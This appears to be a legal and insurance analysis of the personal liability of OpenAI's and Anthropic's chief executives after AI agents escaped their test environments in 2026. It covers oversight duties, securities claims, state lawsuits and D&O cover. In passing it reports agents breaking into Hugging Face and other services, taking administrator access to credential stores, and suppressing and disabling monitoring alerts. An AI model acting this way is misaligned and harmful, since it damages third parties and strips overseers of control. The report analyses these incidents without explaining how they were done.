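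On the public facts, such a claim against Altman would probably fail. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but as far as is publicly known, they reached only an internal team and the staff on call. The California Attorney General's Office blames an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A chief executive has a lot of influence over a company's culture, but that influence doesn't amount to ordering any particular act. The claim would be much stronger if records showed that Altman approved the restart of the tests on July 7 knowing that agents were still getting out, but nothing public suggests that he did.

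Both men have warned for years that AI could be dangerous. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A plaintiff would quote these statements to a jury, and they make it hard for either man to say that the danger had never occurred to him. But *Frances T.* is about a specific hazard, and believing that AI may end the world is different from knowing about a flaw in a particular sandbox. A hacked company would have an even weaker case against Amodei, since Anthropic's known incidents have caused no reported damage.

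### The duty of oversight

Shareholders, by contrast, complain that bad leadership cost their company money. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their leaders' duties to them. Shareholders usually have to bring these cases as derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages.

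The duty of oversight requires a company's leaders to set up controls and act on warnings. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists, but would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

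Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Delaware's Supreme Court turned Allen's remarks into a test. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. In both situations, the plaintiff must prove that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The defendants were directors of a bank that had paid $50 million for not reporting suspicious transactions. They won because the bank had a reasonable compliance program, even though the program had failed.

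*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to sue directors for failing to oversee a central risk. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company's managers knew of bad test results, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors could not leave it to the managers.

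These three cases were about directors. In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers have the same duty within their own area of responsibility. They must gather information and report serious warnings upward. The defendant was the head of human resources, whose area was the company's staff. A chief executive's area is normally the entire company, so the ruling matters a great deal for Altman and Amodei. As with directors, though, an officer is liable only if they acted in bad faith.

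The McDonald's shareholders still lost. Before bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show that most of the directors could not decide the matter impartially. In March 2023 Laster found that the shareholders had no valid claim against the directors, who had responded to the problem. The directors could therefore decide impartially whether to sue the officer, so Laster dismissed the claim against him too. An independent board can be enough to protect a chief executive from a derivative suit.

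Boeing shareholders got past this stage in a lawsuit against the company's directors. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular process for monitoring it. A judge let the case proceed in September 2021. It settled two months later for $237.5 million, so no court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty.

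Shareholders have been less successful when the problem was computer security. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had used to enter its customers' systems. The shareholders alleged that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years. The judge thought this was far from ideal but didn't see bad faith. It also mattered that SolarWinds was the victim of someone else's crime, and that the directors had not let the company break the law. An AI developer whose own agents did the hacking could not so easily say that its leaders had kept it within the law, because shareholders could argue that they had let the company break laws against hacking.

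OpenAI would probably pass the first branch of the test because its nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, questions whether the committee has enough staff and resources. It also says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, just before the Hugging Face break-in. If both criticisms are fair, they show weak oversight, but leaders fail this branch of the Delaware test only if they utterly failed to set up controls.

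The second branch depends on which warnings reached the chief executive, and when. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. This suggests that Altman did not know about it in time to stop it, which helps him against a claim that he ignored warnings. But it also suggests that the company's internal reporting was slow, which could count against him.

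After July 21 nobody at the top of OpenAI could claim not to know of the risk, so a later escape would put Altman at greater legal risk than the well-known one. There have been further warnings. Boone says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's complaint also quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

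However, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Even if these measures turn out to be inadequate, a shareholder would have to prove that Altman consciously ignored the problem, which would be hard when his company had stopped its most important work for eleven days. The measures would also be hard to use against him, because California's rules of evidence don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that someone was negligent before it.

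Anthropic's shareholders would have a weaker case because, as far as anyone knows, the company has lost less money to its incidents. The largest group of shareholders, those who first bought shares in November, also couldn't sue over what its models did in the summer, because a shareholder bringing a derivative suit generally must have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. Early investors and employees who held shares at the time could sue.

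### Protection against shareholders

The business judgment rule stops courts from second-guessing decisions that a company's leaders made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. If Altman had decided after a proper briefing to leave safeguards out of OpenAI's tests, the rule would probably protect him from shareholders, even though the result was a disaster. It would not protect him if he had never considered the matter, because the rule covers only actual decisions.

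A conflict of interest would also remove the protection. *OpenAI Report Card* says Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, and it lists similar ties for other directors. These ties would matter if shareholders challenged a deal between OpenAI and one of those companies. They have little to do with how OpenAI isolates its tests, but shareholders might cite the directors' ties to argue that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue Altman.

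The business judgment rule also doesn't apply to claims by outsiders such as Hugging Face, because it concerns only what leaders owe to their own company. Nor does it cover deliberate law-breaking, however profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners, a judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The rule would not protect an executive who knew that agents were hacking other companies and let the hacking continue because the results were useful.

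Many Delaware companies also limit damages through a clause in their charter. The clause can free directors from paying for carelessness, including gross negligence, but never for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Since 2022 it can also cover senior officers, but only when shareholders sue for their own losses, not when they sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Because Altman and Amodei are officers as well as directors, shareholders could bring a derivative suit against either of them for gross negligence as chief executive, without proving bad faith, and the clause could not protect him from damages. The shareholders would still have to overcome the board's power to decide whether the company sues.

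Both companies are public benefit corporations, a Delaware form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company affects. This requirement does not give the victims of a rogue agent a claim. Under the statute, the public benefit does not create a duty from directors to outsiders, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less than 2%.

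The threshold is therefore much higher for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion in June, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion, and only a few very large investors could sue. Anthropic is now listed, so a group of shareholders with $2 million in shares could sue. The threshold applies only to lawsuits about the balance, not to claims under *Caremark*.

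The public benefit corporation form mostly protects an executive, because it lets him spend money on safety even when shareholders would rather keep it. But it also takes away the excuse of competitive pressure. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not profits, in matters of safety and security. A director who defended a risky test by citing competitive pressure would be admitting that he broke this agreement. The mission also makes a court more likely to call the containment of agents "mission critical".

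### What investors were told

An executive who misleads investors can personally owe them money. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private as well as public companies. An investor must prove that the executive made a false or misleading statement about something important, that he knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on it and lost money when the truth came out.

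Kalinich's test needs correcting here. The business judgment rule protects decisions about how to run a company, such as how much to spend on monitoring, but it does not protect false statements to investors, however sensible they may have seemed at the time. A court would ask what the statement meant to a reasonable investor and what the executive knew. Vague optimism usually does not create liability. OpenAI's declaration that safety is "core to our mission" is probably too general to prove false, whereas a statement that every test runs under constant supervision could be checked.

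California's complaint describes similar assurances, alleging that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Failing to disclose the others would not by itself violate Rule 10b-5. An investor would have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. They would also have to show that Altman was responsible for that statement, since the Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it.

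A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement for the sale, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or left out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. They can sue the company, its directors and everyone who signed the document, and the chief executive must sign it. The company has almost no defense if the statement was false, but an executive can avoid liability by proving that he investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement was true.

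Anthropic is now in this position. It published its prospectus on October 26, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the offering was the largest ever. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still preparing for an offering in late October and does not appear to have gone public by early December.

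Damages under section 11 are roughly the fall from the offering price, minus any part of the fall not caused by the error in the prospectus. If such an error made Anthropic's shares fall 10% below the offering price, buyers who still held all the shares sold would have lost about $8.1 billion. An executive who signed the document and could not prove that he had checked it properly could be jointly liable with the company for the full amount. Few people could pay even a thousandth of that, and most such cases end in a settlement funded by the company and its insurers.

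Anthropic seems to have protected itself well, though. Nolan reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic warns that its models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that misbehavior inside the company could lead to models operating outside its intended controls. An investor who loses money after a model escapes will have difficulty arguing that Anthropic failed to disclose the risk.

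A warning can still mislead if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that this could be misleading, partly because the company's leaders had allegedly received an internal memo about the flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic had disclosed breakouts by its models before it sold any shares to the public, and the prospectus states as a fact that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Anthropic is therefore less exposed than Alphabet was, unless it left out an incident much worse than those already known.

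Investors also have no loss to claim for yet, or at least had none on the first day, when the shares jumped. Amodei's many public warnings help him against investors, because they have to show that he hid the danger. The same warnings would hurt him in a lawsuit by a victim, who wants to show that he knew about it.

### Lawsuits by states and regulators

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit is the most developed attempt to hold Altman personally liable. The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance. According to the complaint, Altman personally directed the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT and chose which features went into production. It also alleges that he took part in, approved and benefited from the deception, and cites his claim that a new version of ChatGPT was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

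Florida's courts generally require a state to show that an individual knew about a deceptive practice and either took part in it or had the power to control it. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses Altman and OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. These allegations are much more specific than a claim that Altman was in charge, presumably on purpose, but so far they are unproven.

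The Florida suit against OpenAI and Altman has so far produced only a ruling on which court will hear it. OpenAI's side had moved the case to federal court, and in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether Altman had done anything wrong.

Florida first cited rogue agents in the case on September 28, when it requested a temporary order on model development. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents the state cites, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and at RubyGems, a code-sharing service, and the access to Australia's Medicare statistics. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these were presumably trivial.

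Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the proposed order as directed at both Altman and OpenAI. If a judge granted it in that form and Altman knowingly disobeyed it, he could be fined or even jailed for contempt of court. This would be a more immediate personal risk than damages, and no victim would have to prove a loss. The motion also uses Altman's own words to argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed this kind of restraint.

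A private lawsuit also names Altman as an individual. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), published by Tech Justice Law, includes claims of product liability and negligence. It dates from June, before any of the escapes became public. Plaintiffs often name a famous executive to put pressure on the company, so his being named is weak evidence that he will have to pay.

California could still add Altman to its lawsuit over Hugging Face as one of the unnamed "Does" if it did not know the relevant facts when it sued. The attorney general says that OpenAI has withheld most of those facts. California courts have made individuals pay penalties under the Unfair Competition Law when they personally took part in the unlawful practice and controlled it. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), for example, the president of a company that sold misleading discount coupons was liable. If each incident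 counted as one violation, Altman would owe about $200,000, a small sum for him. A finding that he had personally deceived the public would be worse for him, because shareholders and other plaintiffs could use it in their own cases.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another part of the complaint, in which agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Some agents also reached records containing the names, birth dates and addresses of other organizations' employees. Executives usually hear about an intrusion of that size. If Altman made reassuring public statements after hearing about it, the state would have the personal link to him that its complaint currently lacks.

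The FTC, which is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, has punished a chief executive for poor security before. In 2022 it accused Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of ignoring security problems that led to the exposure of about 2.5 million customers' data. Rellas did not have to pay anything, but for ten years the settlement requires him to set up a security program at any sizable company he runs that collects customers' data. One of the four commissioners objected to naming him, arguing that the head of a large company has to delegate. That objection would be stronger for the head of OpenAI or Anthropic.

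Executives face more personal legal risk from concealing an incident than from the incident itself. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, because he had hidden a 2016 data theft from the FTC while it was investigating the company. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security over allegedly misleading statements, but lost most of its case in 2024 and dropped the rest in 2025. Employees have alleged that unnamed OpenAI executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki incident, but nobody has publicly shown that Altman was involved or that anyone lied to an investigator.

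### The strongest route, and the limits of Rayner's view

The routes differ a lot in who can use them and in how far the public facts go.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Altman | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal wrongdoing | A hacked company | He took part, or carelessly ignored a danger he knew or should have known about | No public sign that the warnings reached him | No reported damage |
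| Duty of oversight | Shareholders, for the company | He knowingly failed to set up controls or act on warnings | Weak, since OpenAI has responded | Weaker, with smaller losses |
| Misleading investors | People who bought or sold shares | A false statement, knowledge or recklessness, and a loss | No known false statement to investors | No known false statement |
| Errors in a prospectus | Buyers of the shares on offer | An important error or omission | Not yet available | Available, but no known error |
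| Consumer protection | States and the FTC | A deceptive or unfair practice and his part in it | Florida has sued, mainly over ChatGPT | The FTC is investigating the company |

The strongest route to personal liability is a claim over misleading statements. A state would be the most likely to bring one against Altman, because it does not need to have bought shares or lost money, and California has already collected statements by OpenAI that it considers false. Proof of Altman's own part in those statements is still missing. Amodei's risk comes from the prospectus, because an investor suing over it would not have to prove intent. But that claim requires an error in the prospectus, and nobody has found one, so Altman is currently in the weaker position even though the law is harsher for Amodei. Kalinich was therefore right to look at what executives say, although business judgment is the wrong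 test for it.

Rayner's view is broader than the law because it doesn't separate the chief executive's liability from the company's. A lack of control over an agent is good evidence that the developer was negligent, but not that the chief executive approved the test, saw the warnings or lied about the safeguards. Nearly every route to personal liability above requires something of that sort. Even the prospectus claim, which comes closest to liability without fault, depends on an error in the prospectus rather than on an agent's escape.

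American law has a rule like Rayner's for food, drugs and a few other dangers to public health. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses. He hadn't put them there or told anyone to ignore them, but he could be convicted because he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. He would have had a defense only if he had been powerless to prevent it. He was fined $250. The rule depends on statutes covering those dangers, and lawmakers have not written one for AI agents. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI penalize developers, as would the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress.

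## What directors' and officers' insurance would cover

If Sam Altman or Dario Amodei were sued over a rogue agent, his company would normally pay his lawyers, and its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance would reimburse it for much of the bill. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its policy, so most of what follows relies on wording common in the American market. It also assumes that the policy has no AI exclusion, although some insurers have begun to add them.

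### Sides A, B and C

A D&O policy usually has three parts. Side A pays an executive's legal fees, settlements and judgments when the company cannot, for example because it is bankrupt or legally barred from paying. Side B reimburses the company when it pays those costs for an executive. Side C covers the company's own liability, which for a listed company usually means only securities claims, such as a lawsuit by investors who say the company misled them. Sides B and C have a retention, the amount the company must pay before the insurer does, but Side A usually has none.

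Because of the limit on Side C, D&O insurance would do little for a listed developer sued by a hacked company. If a payroll company sued both Anthropic and Amodei, the policy could help pay for Amodei's defense, but Anthropic would have to rely on its technology or cyber policy for its own. Private companies can often buy a broader Side C that covers most kinds of lawsuit, though with more exclusions, so OpenAI may have more of this cover than Anthropic does. A listed company also usually pays its own costs of answering the Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents, though many policies pay for an executive's lawyer if investigators want an interview.

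All three parts normally share one limit, and legal fees count towards it. IPO Hub, a website for companies planning to list, warns that defense costs can consume most of a $25 million policy and leave very little for a settlement. *AI Washing*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes a lawsuit against GitLab, a software company whose shares had fallen 21% in one day. Investors sued over GitLab's statements about its AI features. The court dismissed the whole case, so GitLab owed the investors nothing, but it needed lawyers until the final judgment in January 2026.

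Many companies buy an extra layer of insurance that pays only under Side A, so that the company's own claims can't use up the executives' cover. This layer often has fewer exclusions than the policies beneath it, and it may pay if an insurer below it goes bankrupt or wrongly refuses a claim.

### Why Side A matters even for a rich company

Indemnification is a company's promise to cover its executives' legal costs and debts. Under Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law, when an outsider sues, the company may pay an executive's legal fees, settlement or judgment if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was not harming the company's interests. So if Hugging Face sued Altman for carelessness and won, OpenAI could probably pay his legal fees and the judgment. Companies usually pay the lawyers during the case, in return for the executive's promise to repay the money if he turns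 out not to qualify.

The rule is different in a derivative suit, where the company itself receives the damages. The company may pay an executive's legal fees, but lawyers generally read section 145 as forbidding it to pay his settlement or judgment. Otherwise OpenAI could give Altman $100 million to pay damages to OpenAI, and the shareholders would gain nothing. If a court finds the executive liable, the company needs the court's permission to pay even his legal fees.

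Insurance avoids this problem because the money comes from outside the company, and section 145 expressly lets companies buy insurance for liabilities they could not legally cover themselves. Boeing's insurers, for example, paid the entire settlement of the derivative suit over the 737 MAX.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. It could reimburse Amodei for almost any judgment an outsider won against him, but it could not simply pay his share of a derivative settlement.

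Delaware has allowed a partial way around this since 2022 by letting companies provide the cover through a captive, an insurance company that the policyholder owns. The captive may not pay for a deliberate crime or fraud that a court has established in a final ruling, and shareholders must receive notice if it is going to fund a derivative settlement. A developer that could not buy enough Side A cover might put several hundred million dollars into a captive. The arrangement comes close to the circular payment that the old rule prevented.

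Side A could also matter for errors in a prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify its executives for violations of the Securities Act of 1933. If a court agreed, Anthropic couldn't pay damages that Amodei owed for an error in its prospectus. But the company and its insurers would probably fund any settlement, as they do in most such cases.

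### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer has $150 million of D&O cover. Sides A, B and C share $100 million of it, and the other $50 million is for Side A only. After one of the developer's agents attacks several companies, shareholders bring a derivative suit against the chief executive and the directors. Defense costs use up $20 million of the shared cover, and the defendants then settle for $160 million.

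The shared cover has $80 million left. With the $50 million of Side A cover, $130 million is available for the settlement, which leaves $30 million uninsured. The leaders would have to pay that themselves, because the company can't pay it for them.

The table compares this case with two variations and leaves out retentions. In the first, investors bring a class action over misleading statements instead. In the second, the leaders face the same derivative suit, but an earlier case against the company has already used up all $100 million of the shared cover.

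| Who pays the $160 million settlement | Derivative suit | Investors' class action | Derivative suit after an earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared insurance | $80 million | $80 million | 0 |
| Side A insurance | $50 million | 0 | $50 million |
| Company | 0 | $80 million | 0 |
| Leaders | $30 million | 0 | $110 million |

The class action is the safest for the leaders, even though the settlement is the same size and less insurance covers it, because the money goes to investors and the company is free to pay whatever the shared insurance does not. The earlier case is the most dangerous for them. Many policies require insurers to pay the executives' bills before the company's, but that helps only if both are due at about the same time.

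Few leaders would agree to a settlement that left $30 million uncovered by insurance. Shareholders' lawyers usually find out how much insurance there is and settle within it, because collecting from individuals is slow and uncertain. The case in the example would probably settle for closer to $130 million, though the lawyers might hold out for more from someone as rich as Altman.

### Injuries, damaged property and professional services

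D&O policies normally exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage, which fall under general liability insurance. The National Law Review makes this point about a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Bodily injury is an old risk even when AI is the alleged cause. D&O insurance can still apply, however, if a lawsuit alleges wrongful acts by the company's leaders.

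The bodily injury exclusion would matter only if a rogue agent injured someone, which none is known to have done. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family might sue the developer's chief executive, and his D&O policy wouldn't pay. Shareholders might also sue him because the death made the share price fall. If the policy excludes claims "for" bodily injury, it would still cover the shareholders' lawsuit, but if it excludes claims "arising out of" bodily injury, the insurer could try to refuse to pay.

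Policies for listed companies mostly use the narrower wording or make an exception for shareholders' lawsuits. Boeing's insurers paid even though the lawsuit followed two fatal crashes. But insurers may become less generous. Abrams, writing about the Raine case, asks whether D&O insurers should now take into account lawsuits against executives that follow from harm caused by chatbots.

The property damage exclusion should be less of a problem for an executive. General liability insurance doesn't cover wiped or copied files because they fall outside its definition of tangible property, and the same definition should keep them out of this exclusion.

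A professional services exclusion removes cover for claims over the work a company does for its customers, which technology errors and omissions insurance is supposed to cover. The exclusion is common in policies for private companies and rare in those for listed ones, so it is a bigger concern for OpenAI than for Anthropic. If OpenAI's technology insurer refused to pay for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI was not providing a service to anyone, its D&O insurer could hardly apply this exclusion. If an agent escaped while working for a paying customer, the exclusion could remove cover for a claim that the chief executive had supervised the product badly, unless the policy exempts such claims from it.

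All of these exclusions depend on the type of harm or work involved, not on what anyone knew, so earlier escapes do not affect them.

In January 2026, the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2026) warned more broadly that D&O policies exclude "negligence in processes" and might not cover failures to oversee AI. This seems overstated, because D&O policies usually define a wrongful act to include neglect and breach of duty, and failures of oversight are one of the main reasons to buy the insurance. After the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm Vorys gave the milder advice to check cyber, professional liability and D&O policies for possible gaps.

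### Proven fraud

D&O policies exclude fraud, deliberate crimes and illegal profits, but most apply this exclusion only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. Until then the insurer has to keep paying the executive's lawyers, though it may be able to demand the money back if he loses. A settlement contains no finding of fraud, so an executive who settles normally keeps his cover. This gives him a strong reason to settle a claim that he breached his duty of oversight, because shareholders have to prove at trial that he acted in bad faith.

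A case involving the fruit company Dole is a useful precedent. In 2015 a Delaware judge found that its chief executive, David Murdock, had cheated shareholders when he bought the company. Murdock settled before the judgment became final, and one of the insurers, RSUI, refused to pay. It argued that California's ban on insurance for wilful acts applied because Dole was based in California. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court applied Delaware law instead, because Dole was a Delaware corporation, and held that Delaware does not forbid insurance for fraud. The policy's fraud exclusion did not apply because there had been no final judgment.

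OpenAI and Anthropic are also based in California and incorporated in Delaware. A California court might not follow the Dole decision, so after a large settlement the developer would want to sue in Delaware before its insurer could sue in California.

Known escapes by AI agents make a finding of deliberate wrongdoing more likely. But the exclusion for such wrongdoing would apply only after a final judgment, and most policies would not apply it to directors who did not know about the wrongdoing.

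California bans insurance coverage in unfair-competition cases brought by the state, even without proof of fraud. If the attorney general added Altman to the lawsuit over Hugging Face, an insurer probably couldn't pay his penalties or his lawyers on those claims. The ban applies to insurers, so OpenAI could still pay the lawyers itself.

### Whether earlier escapes would defeat a later claim

Suppose an agent escapes in March 2027 and shareholders sue the chief executive in June. The insurer that sold the 2027 policy may say that the developer hid the escapes of 2026. Insurers often ask whether anyone at a company knows of facts that could lead to a claim, especially when the company buys new or larger cover. If the answer was false, the insurer may be able to reject claims that arise from those facts, or cancel the policy.

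Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in was public by July 21. Any insurer that sold OpenAI a policy after that should have known about it. The Australian case is more difficult, because OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks before it told Services Australia on September 10. If OpenAI had bought cover on September 1 and left the Australian incident out of its answer to the insurer, the insurer would have had a good argument that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. The insurer would also want to know whether OpenAI had disclosed every loss of control it knew of, or only those it had made public.

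Executives usually have better protection than the company. Many policies don't hold one person's knowledge against another, although they often hold the chief executive's knowledge against the company. Insurers also commonly promise to cancel Side A cover only for unpaid premiums. A director who knew nothing of the earlier escapes would probably still have insurance, even if the company lost its own.

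The insurer could also argue that the 2027 lawsuit belongs to the 2026 policy. When D&O policies combine related claims into one, they date the combined claim from the earliest. Delaware's Supreme Court took a broad view of what counts as related in a 2025 ruling on the drug company Alexion. Alexion had told its insurers about an SEC investigation in 2015, and investors sued it in 2016, after a new policy had begun. The court found that the lawsuit was linked to the investigation and so fell under the older policy.

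Moving a claim to an older policy does no harm if that policy still has money left. If earlier lawsuits have used up the money, the leaders may have no insurance for the new claim. Two escapes through the same flaw in the same sandbox would probably count as related. An escape from an internal test and a later failure in a commercial product probably would not, especially if the developer had replaced its controls in between.

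Shareholders make this problem worse for the defendants. To win on the duty of oversight, they will probably describe years of ignored warnings as a single failure. The better they connect the escapes, the easier it is for the insurer to argue that their lawsuit falls under an exhausted policy. That could also hurt the shareholders, who want to collect insurance money.

A developer can also put later lawsuits under its current policy by reporting a problem early, which insurers call giving notice of circumstances. The notice has to be specific about what happened, who might sue and why. A warning that agents sometimes escape would be too vague. OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face break-in to its insurers in July 2026 and added the other organizations as it found them.

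If a company gives notice, every lawsuit that follows from the reported events has to share that year's limit. Not giving notice is usually riskier, because the next insurer will know about any escape that has been in the news and may exclude it by name, and then neither year's policy would pay. If a developer reported an escape properly, a later claim would usually fall under the older policy, but concealing the escape could defeat the claim altogether. An escape that nobody at the company had noticed would not count as prior knowledge, though a later claim could still be related to it.

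Going public complicates this further, because a company's private policy usually stops covering new conduct at the offering and a public-company policy takes over. *Is your company ready to go public* (2026), a guide from the insurance broker HUB International, reports that cover for earlier acts is readily available for claims over the roadshow, the series of meetings in which a company promotes its shares. But a lawsuit that combined breakouts at Anthropic in the summer with statements in its November prospectus might involve both policies, and each insurer could say that the other should pay.

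### Anthropic's filing and the market for cover

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed "rising D&O costs" and uncapped indemnities in its share-offering filing of October 26. Neither disclosure reveals much about rogue agents. Companies that go public routinely warn that D&O insurance will cost more, because they face more lawsuits and need higher limits. The D&O Diary, a blog about executives' liability, calls lawsuits over public offerings one of the most severe risks that D&O insurers cover for listed companies, though it was writing about the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

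"Uncapped indemnities" could mean promises to protect officers from lawsuits or promises to protect customers, since technology companies make both. If some of Anthropic's uncapped promises are to Amodei and its other officers, Delaware law would still bar the company from using them to pay an officer's settlement in a derivative suit.

The governance rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) may do more to protect Amodei. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the board. That should help the board show that it can decide impartially whether to sue him, and so get a derivative suit dismissed before Side A has to pay a settlement. Shareholders would reply that the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

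Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17, two days before trading began. In a lawsuit over the prospectus, a court would look at the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so investors could also base a claim on an important incident that Anthropic learned of after October 26 and left out. Anthropic warned in its October filing that insurers might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

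The D&O market was favorable to buyers before the escapes became public. HUB reported in February 2026 that prices and retentions were still falling for companies going public, and that many insurers in the United States, Bermuda and London were willing to sell. In May, PropertyCasualty360's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also found abundant capacity, but reported closer scrutiny of AI. Primary insurers might ask for more data and evidence of good governance, while excess insurers faced questions about whether their prices were high enough. Insurers and customers were negotiating the wording of the fraud and related-claims provisions, two of the terms that a rogue-agent case would test.

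There is less evidence from after July. In mid-October, Snape (2026) reported in *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* that an executive at Relation, an insurance broker, advised brokers to help companies assess their cover well before an offering. This fits with underwriters having become stricter, but a broker has an interest in starting early. *A Practical Guide to Managing AI-Related Directors & Officers Liability*, by Hunton, a law firm that represents policyholders, argues that insurers can't price AI risk because they don't know how to quantify it. None of these accounts gives a premium for OpenAI or Anthropic, or shows that an insurer has refused to renew either company's policy.

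If insurers charged too much, a developer could go without D&O insurance. Tesla did not renew its policy in 2019 because it decided the quotes were too high. Elon Musk, its chief executive, personally promised to provide similar protection for a year. Tesla's directors therefore depended on Musk's money while they were supposed to be supervising him.

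## How insurers are excluding AI losses and selling separate cover

Cyber, liability and directors' policies can pay for losses caused by a rogue agent only if they don't exclude AI. Since 2025 many American insurers have been securing the right to exclude it. A few others now sell affirmative AI cover (policies that name the AI losses they pay for), though for much smaller sums.

### The requests of 2025

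In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to use new exclusions. These would let them refuse claims tied to AI systems, including chatbots and agents, according to Tom's Hardware. Each American state regulates insurance separately, and an insurer generally has to file new wording for ordinary business policies with a state before using it there.

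Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was only a minor part of a product. Tom's Hardware doesn't quote Great American's wording. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that AIG told a newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

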